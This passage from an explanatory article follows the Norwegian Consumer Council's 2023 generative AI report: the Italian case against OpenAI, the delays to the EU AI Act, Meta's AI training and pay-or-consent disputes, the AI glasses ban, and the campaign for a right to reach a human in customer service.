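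Myrstad and Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, signed the letter to Biden as co-chairs of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's digital policy committee. The letter asked policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to "use existing laws and regulations", be cautious about generative AI in the public sector, and "adopt new legislative measures" (Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, 2023). It also asked that clearly harmful uses be "barred completely" and that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials, not undermine binding standards. The letter cited the Norwegian report alongside reports by two of the Dialogue's American members.

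### The reception in the press and in Denmark

The launch got some international coverage, mostly about the joint appeal. Chadwick (2023) summarised the report for Euronews and quoted BEUC at length in *EU countries should launch 'urgent investigations' into generative AI, consumer groups say*. The law firm Lewis Silkin covered the campaign in *Consumer groups call for action on generative AI* (2023).

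In September 2023, Krag asked the Danish parliament's digital affairs committee to hear Myrstad, whom he described as the report's main author (Krag, 2023, *Præsentation om AI og forbrugerrettigheder*). Myrstad spoke to the committee on 29 November, and its members then asked the minister for digital affairs, Marie Bjerre, to comment on his recommendations.

In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Udvalget for Digitalisering og It*, Bjerre (2023) replied on 22 December that the recommendations described some of the challenges quite well. She agreed that effective enforcement was essential, but said that existing or upcoming laws, including the AI Act, dealt with most of the recommendations, and that rules should not slow innovation unnecessarily.

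This was a fair answer to the question Bjerre was asked. The committee had asked about Norwegian Consumer Council slides that contained only the eight principles and a general call for enforcement and new laws, so she didn't have to say what she thought of pre-approval, outside audits or limits on emojis. Her answer was less convincing on enforcement, because a right to correction is of little use if the company says it can't correct its model.

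The committee also asked about the Danish group's letter. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Udvalget for Digitalisering og It*, Bjerre said that she shared the group's concerns and that ministries were coordinating to enforce the law effectively. She pointed to DKK 100 million (about USD 15 million) for AI research and development in 2024, but this funding does not meet the group's request that regulators investigate products already on the market.

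### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted before the report came out. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (Wery, 2023) criticised the decision as rushed and poorly reasoned, and said it missed the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR.

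ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a new privacy notice, an opt-out and age requirements. The Consumer Council called the changes "quick fixes" and worried that the Garante had accepted them too easily.

The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a fine of EUR 15 million against OpenAI, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before training began, which was very close to the Consumer Council's complaint. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy information, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a data breach to the Garante. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

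OpenAI appealed and won on jurisdiction, under the same rule that had sent the Google case to Dublin. OpenAI had no European headquarters when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland.

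The judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and held that a case must move to the new lead authority if no final decision has been made. On 18 March 2026 she annulled the whole order. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

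PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the ruling gives companies a reason to open an office in a country whose regulator they prefer. But a single lead authority also protects companies from separate and perhaps conflicting decisions in every country. The result must have frustrated the Consumer Council after its long wait for the same Irish authority in the Google case.

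Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count seems to omit the Garante's EUR 5 million fine against Replika's developer in 2025. In July 2026 the Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for failings that included weak protection of children. The fine was only EUR 158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

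The European Data Protection Board answered some of the report's legal questions in an opinion in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the GDPR can apply to the model itself. It also accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" can justify training if the company needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. This makes it less likely that general-purpose models are unlawful in themselves.

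The report was too cautious about whether the Digital Services Act covers generative AI, describing the Act as "seemingly not directly applicable". In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's stricter duties for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

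### The AI Act and its delays

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. BEUC and the Consumer Council had favoured the European Parliament's version, which gave consumers new rights and put duties on the developers of all large general-purpose models.

Some of what the report asked for is now in place. People can complain to an authority about an AI system, ask for an explanation of certain decisions, and take collective legal action. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

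The Act does much less about chatbots that imitate people. It bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and otherwise mostly requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Consumer Council had argued that this kind of notice was not enough. Developers must document their models' energy use for regulators, but they don't have to publish it, and the Act does not require them to report water use. Makers of most high-risk systems can check the systems themselves, without outside approval.

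BEUC was disappointed with the deal. It welcomed collective legal action but said the law relied too much on companies' goodwill. For example, the strict rules for high-risk systems would mostly not apply to virtual assistants and AI toys.

The EU then postponed those strict rules in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act for the first time. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amending law as an attempt to reduce the burden on companies and fix problems with implementation. The law set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) and on marking AI-generated content (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

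| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The last of these rules will apply more than five years after the Danish group's letter, rather than the three or four years the group estimated. The delay strengthens the argument for using older laws in the meantime. The amendment also added new prohibitions that benefit consumers, including a ban on explicit deepfakes, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

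EU laws take effect later in Norway than in the EU, because Norway must first incorporate them into its own law. In November 2023, Forbrukerrådet (2023) complained that late adoption of the Digital Services Act and of EU rules on collective legal action left Norwegian consumers with weaker protection than other Europeans. The Digital Services Act was still not in force in Norway in February 2025, when Forbrukerrådet (2025) repeated the complaint. In June 2025, the government published a draft law to introduce the AI Act and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026.

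### Compensation and digital fairness

The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and courts may presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the consumer to prove. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help someone made ill by a chatbot, but it does not cover embarrassment or a damaged reputation alone. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a victim of bad advice from a chatbot may face the same problem as the Austrian newspaper reader.

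The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over discrimination or damaged reputations therefore depend largely on national law, a situation the Consumer Council had wanted to change.

The Council had also asked the Commission to use a review of consumer law to broaden the rules on unfair practices. That review, finished in October 2024, found that existing laws did not protect people well enough online. The Commission now plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would deal with dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. If the act recognizes that companies can take users' time and attention unfairly, it could settle whether the rules on unfair practices cover chatbots that pretend to be in love.

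### The United States

Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, four months after TACD's letter. It told federal agencies to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, much as the letter had asked. But the administration had been working on AI policy before the letter arrived, and nothing suggests that the letter caused the order. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

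In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they protect children. The FTC issued the orders a little over two years after the letter, under an older power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to enforcement, but it is less than the enforcement TACD had asked for.

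### The argument for fewer rules

Some critics thought from the start that the campaign was unrealistic. The Berlin lawyer Niko Härting told Fortune (2023) that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against ChatGPT during the AI Act negotiations. He was largely right about EU regulators, but Italy's national regulator acted at almost the same time.

Companies have mainly argued that the rules overlap and hold Europe back. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act because they found its requirements unclear and complicated. Privacy law had already delayed Google's chatbot Bard. Google released it in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the first launch, once it had made changes the Irish data protection authority had asked for.

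The Consumer Council answered that lawmakers should decide what is necessary for safety, whatever the industry says is technically feasible. That is a weak reply to a company that can't tell what the law requires. The Council's case for enforcement is stronger, because investigations and rulings would make the existing rules clearer.

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it, partly to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. As of July 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

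## The Consumer Council's work on AI and platforms after the report

After 2023, the Consumer Council turned its general claims about generative AI into complaints and demands about particular products. It most often targeted Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Training AI on users' posts

In early June 2024, Meta told European users that it would soon train generative AI on their posts and pictures. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form before 26 June. On 6 June the Consumer Council and noyb complained to Datatilsynet, and noyb (2024) filed similar complaints in ten other countries. In Forbrukerrådet's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), Inger Lise Blyverket, then the Consumer Council's director, called the matter urgent because nobody can remove personal data from a model after training.

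Meta relied on "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Whether people's rights outweigh the company's interest depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. If Meta needs consent, it can't use the posts of someone who ignores the notice, but if it can rely on legitimate interest, it can use them until the person objects, which most people probably never will.

In the Norwegian complaint, noyb argued that Meta's interest could not outweigh the interests of more than 400 million people when the company had not defined what the AI was for. Hamburg's data protection authority (Datenschutz Hamburg, 2024) also found Meta's description vague, but noted that European regulators were still working out whether such training required consent.

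The objection form caused a separate dispute. According to the law firm Michalsons, users had to give a reason for objecting. The GDPR gives Meta some support for this requirement, because it ties the right to object to a person's "particular situation". But the Consumer Council also accused Meta of deliberately making the process cumbersome through dark patterns and vague wording.

Meta paused the plan on 14 June, eight days after the complaints. The company called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", as quoted in GRIP's *Meta pauses AI development plans in Europe after privacy complaints*. The complaints may have added pressure, but the DPC, Ireland's data protection authority, had known about the plan since March and had already raised its own concerns with Meta.

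In April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training its AI models on 27 May, arguing that they needed European data to understand the variety of European communities. In a letter to the company, Forbrukerrådet (2025) objected that Meta had not published a proper comparison of its interests with those of users. It also pointed out that the GDPR lets people object at any time, not just before a deadline. Perhaps its best point was that people without accounts, such as a child in someone else's holiday photo, seemed to have no way to opt out.

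The regulators disagreed with the Consumer Council on the main question. The DPC let Meta go ahead, and Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* reports that the DPC required Meta to show by October 2025 that its new safeguards were still in place. Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* lists clearer notices and an easier objection form among these safeguards. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction. After a preliminary review, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

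Datatilsynet had forwarded the Norwegian complaint to Ireland in September 2024. noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, a log of the case, records a preliminary draft decision in May 2025. On 16 March 2026, the DPC decided a parallel complaint, which noyb lists as lost. The Norwegian complaint makes the same argument, so it is unlikely to succeed. The campaign may have helped delay the training by eleven months and make objecting easier, but it did not get users the right to be asked first.

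### Paying for privacy

In July 2023, Datatilsynet temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising without consent, and the EDPB extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area that autumn. In November, Meta responded by letting users either pay about EUR 10 a month for Facebook and Instagram without advertising, or accept tracking and keep using them for free. Critics call this "pay or consent" or "pay or OK".

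The Consumer Council filed a complaint with Datatilsynet about Meta's "pay or OK" model on 29 February 2024 (Forbrukerrådet, *Complaint to Datatilsynet under Article 77(1)*, 2024). Seven other BEUC members complained to their own authorities. The Council argued that users could not give free and informed consent because Meta collected so much data and explained so little about it. In Forbrukerrådet's *The Norwegian Consumer Council files legal complaint against Meta*, Myrstad described the model as Meta's latest attempt to hide its privacy violations.

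Meta's defence had support in a July 2023 judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice wrote that a platform could offer people who refuse tracking an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But the European Data Protection Board concluded in April 2024 that large platforms generally can't obtain valid consent if paying is the only alternative to tracking.

Meta cut the price in November 2024 and added a free version with less personalised advertising. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it EUR 200 million for the earlier version under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest platforms can use their power. Meta said the decision amounted to a tariff on an American company. The Consumer Council thought the fine was far too small. It compared the sum with Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which was about EUR 43.6 billion, or EUR 200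 million about every ten hours.

In December 2025, facing possible penalties beyond the fine, Meta agreed to give EU users a clearer choice between full personalisation and advertising that uses less of their data. The Consumer Council did not mention this when it described the case two months later.

The Commission's decision also doesn't settle the Norwegian complaint, which is about the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act did not yet apply in Norway when the Commission imposed the fine. Complaints that go through Ireland may never lead to a ruling. Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* describes a different Norwegian complaint, which a member of the campaign group filed about Meta's advertising. In April 2026, the DPC asked the member to settle it amicably. By September 2023, the DPC had closed 83% of its 1,097 completed cross-border complaints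 this way. Such settlements are of little use to a consumer organisation that wants a rule for everyone, even if they may satisfy the user who complained.

### "Breaking Free" and enshittification

In February 2026 the Consumer Council widened its criticism from Meta to the whole digital market. Forbrukerrådet's *Breaking Free* (2026) is about "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for how companies make a service worse once users can't easily leave.

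Facebook is the standard example. It first attracted people with a free, useful way to keep in touch with friends. Once their friends were all there, Facebook could fill the feed with advertising and use more of their data without losing them. Advertisers came to depend on Facebook too, because their customers were there, so it could charge them more and give them less. In the end, most of the value went to the company and its shareholders.

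In a competitive market, people would leave, but the Consumer Council describes several things that stop them. A messaging app is useless without one's friends, so a whole group has to move at once. People also hesitate to abandon years of photos or an expensive device. Companies add digital locks, such as those that make printers reject cheaper ink, and the law often forbids customers to break them.

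Enshittification doesn't require a giant company. After the Norwegian smart home firm Futurehome went bankrupt, its new owners began to charge about EUR 100 a year for functions that customers had already paid for. Customers who refused lost key features of their thermostats and lights. The case supports the Consumer Council's argument about lock-in, but it fits less well with the claim that companies behave badly because they are "too big to care". The term is catchy, but the report also applies it to dating apps, streaming prices and supermarket loyalty cards, which makes it rather imprecise as an explanation of what went wrong.

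The chapter on generative AI makes three main criticisms:

- Companies push AI into products whether people want it or not. WhatsApp, for example, put Meta AI in the same field as its search function.
- Cheap AI content crowds out human work. The music service Deezer reported that more than 28% of the music people uploaded to it was entirely AI-generated.
- AI services will themselves get worse, because their owners lose money and will need advertising, higher prices or paid recommendations.

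The last criticism expands on the 2023 warning about advertising in chatbots. By the time of this criticism, OpenAI had announced plans for advertising and shopping in ChatGPT, and Meta planned to use conversations with its AI to target ads. A paid recommendation is harder to spot in a friendly answer than in a list of search results.

The Consumer Council went too far when it wrote that the only question was "how and when" generative AI would get worse. It based this on the companies' losses and on doubts about the technology's usefulness. The mathematical results of 2026 have greatly weakened the second reason. But a useful chatbot could still end up full of advertising, since people would find it harder to give up.

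The main remedy is interoperability, which means that competing services work together. A Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, but someone who leaves Facebook can't follow their friends there from another network. The Digital Markets Act already requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services, and Meta was connecting two of them to WhatsApp when the report came out. The Consumer Council wants the same rule for social media, and wants people to be able to take their photos and contacts with them when they leave a service.

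The Consumer Council also asks public bodies to buy more open-source software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expects to save EUR 15 million a year on Microsoft licences after a one-off investment of EUR 9 million. The Council wants competition authorities to review even small takeovers by the largest companies and to break those companies up where necessary. For example, authorities could separate Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses from their AI services, because rival AI developers depend on the same clouds. According to the campaign page for the Council's *Breaking Free*, more than 70 consumer groups and other organisations joined its letters to policymakers in Europe and the United States.

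Interoperability has critics outside the big platforms. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the private messaging app Signal, argued in 2016 that services run by a single organisation can improve faster than those that share a common standard. His best example is email, which still generally lacks the end-to-end encryption that Signal and WhatsApp could introduce for all their users. The Consumer Council's answer is to keep standards minimal, which makes them easier to adopt but doesn't remove the problem.

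Apple went further in September 2025 and asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act, which it blamed for delays to new features in Europe. The Consumer Council calls it "malicious compliance" when companies withhold products and then blame the law. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the technical obstacles that companies cite are real.

### AI glasses

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. In June 2026, the leader of Norway's Socialist Left Party, Kirsti Bergstø, called for a ban because people could use them to film others secretly. Digi.no's *SV vil forby Meta-briller* reports that the digitalisation minister at the time, Karianne Tung, considered existing law sufficient.

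In Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet* (2026), published on 3 July, Myrstad asked the government to examine a ban on both the glasses and commercial face recognition. He also said opticians had a responsibility of their own, just as parents expect a toy shop not to sell dangerous toys. Less than a week later, Meta tightened its privacy protections after advice from Datatilsynet, according to *Datatilsynet gir råd* (Mehammer, 2026). In August, *Frykter smartbriller snart kan gjenkjenne deg på gata* (Lerø and Günther, 2026) described American media reports that Meta had prepared the glasses for face recognition. Face recognition would make the glasses much more intrusive, since a wearer could learn a stranger's name just by looking at that person.

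The government changed its position on 5 October, when the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced plans for a temporary ban on AI glasses in public places, schools, kindergartens and health institutions. The Consumer Council immediately asked opticians to stop selling the glasses until the authorities had settled whether they were legal. This went beyond the government's plan, which would restrict where people could use the glasses but not their sale.

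Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026) reports that the optician chains Synsam, Brilleland and Interoptik did not answer the news agency NTB's questions that day, while Specsavers said it did not stock smart glasses. Brilleland and Interoptik had a reason to keep selling the glasses, since they belong to EssilorLuxottica, which developed them with Meta and sold more than 7 million pairs worldwide in 2025.

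Meta's head of product was "not particularly enthusiastic" about the ban and hoped the government would consider people who get great value from the glasses (Resvoll, 2026, *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud*). This is a fair point about blind people, for example, because the glasses' assistant can describe what is in front of them. Even Bergstø was open to exceptions for people with special needs. An exception would help them, but it wouldn't address the objection that other people in the room can't easily tell when someone is filming.

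### "I want to talk to a human being"

On 30 November 2026 the Consumer Council returned to the subject of customer service with the report "Jeg vil snakke med et menneske" ("I want to talk to a human being"). It draws on a spring 2026 survey of 2,040 Norwegians, according to kode24's *Bare 4 prosent vil snakke med chatbot på kundeservice* (2026). The Council also checked a sample of companies and found that 57% offered a chatbot.

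*Forbrukerrådet vil lovfeste retten til å snakke med et menneske* (Kaldestad, 2026) reports that only 4% of consumers wanted to contact companies through a chatbot, and that the telephone was still the most popular choice. Just over half said it was often hard to get help when something went wrong. People spent an average of 4.6 hours on a complaint, and 22% of those who met obstacles gave up.

The 4% figure is striking but easy to misread. People who prefer the telephone may still be happy to use a chatbot at midnight, and a company that offers a chatbot may also answer its phone. Nor does the figure show how often chatbots solve the problem. The result about giving up is more worrying, because a consumer right is of little use if exercising it takes too much work. But the survey can't show how often people gave up because of chatbots rather than long queues or hidden phone numbers.

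The Consumer Council wants consumers to have a legal right to reach a human customer service agent, which would turn one of its 2023 principles into law. It also wants contact details that are easy to find and rules to stop chatbots from blocking access to help. The EU already has a narrow version of the right to reach a human. Since June 2026, people who buy financial services online have been able to ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot to explain the contract.

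Companies would have to pay for more staff, but some already think it is worth the money. The energy supplier Gudbrandsdal Energi introduced a chatbot early and later dropped it. Its manager, Marius Røed Sveipe, said many problems are solved faster when a customer can talk to someone who takes responsibility for the case. Klarna had claimed that AI did the work of 700 customer support agents, but it also changed course after the quality of its support fell.

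### The concerns it pursued and those it left to others

The Consumer Council has followed up most consistently on privacy, manipulation, market power and access to human help, but it has also kept working on fraud. In May 2026, it joined other European groups in complaining that Meta, TikTok and Google did too little to stop online scams (Forbrukerrådet, *Forbrukerorganisasjoner sender inn klager i henhold til DSA*, 2026). That September, Myrstad raised security again, warning of security holes in another Meta AI product (Mehammer, *Forbrukerrådet advarer mot Meta Muse*, 2026).

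Companion chatbots were one of the main subjects of the 2023 report. BEUC's *Synthetic Empathy* (2026) examines their risks to consumers and how current EU law deals with them. The Consumer Council briefly mentioned Replika again in "Breaking Free".

The Consumer Council seems to have left the workers who label data, and AI's use of energy and water, mostly to others. "Breaking Free" has a whole chapter on generative AI but covers neither subject. This may be because the Council's usual method depends on showing that a company has broken a law that protects its customers, and low pay in Kenya or a data centre's electricity use is hard to challenge that way. A lack of interest in the environment is a less likely explanation, since the Council works on sustainability elsewhere.
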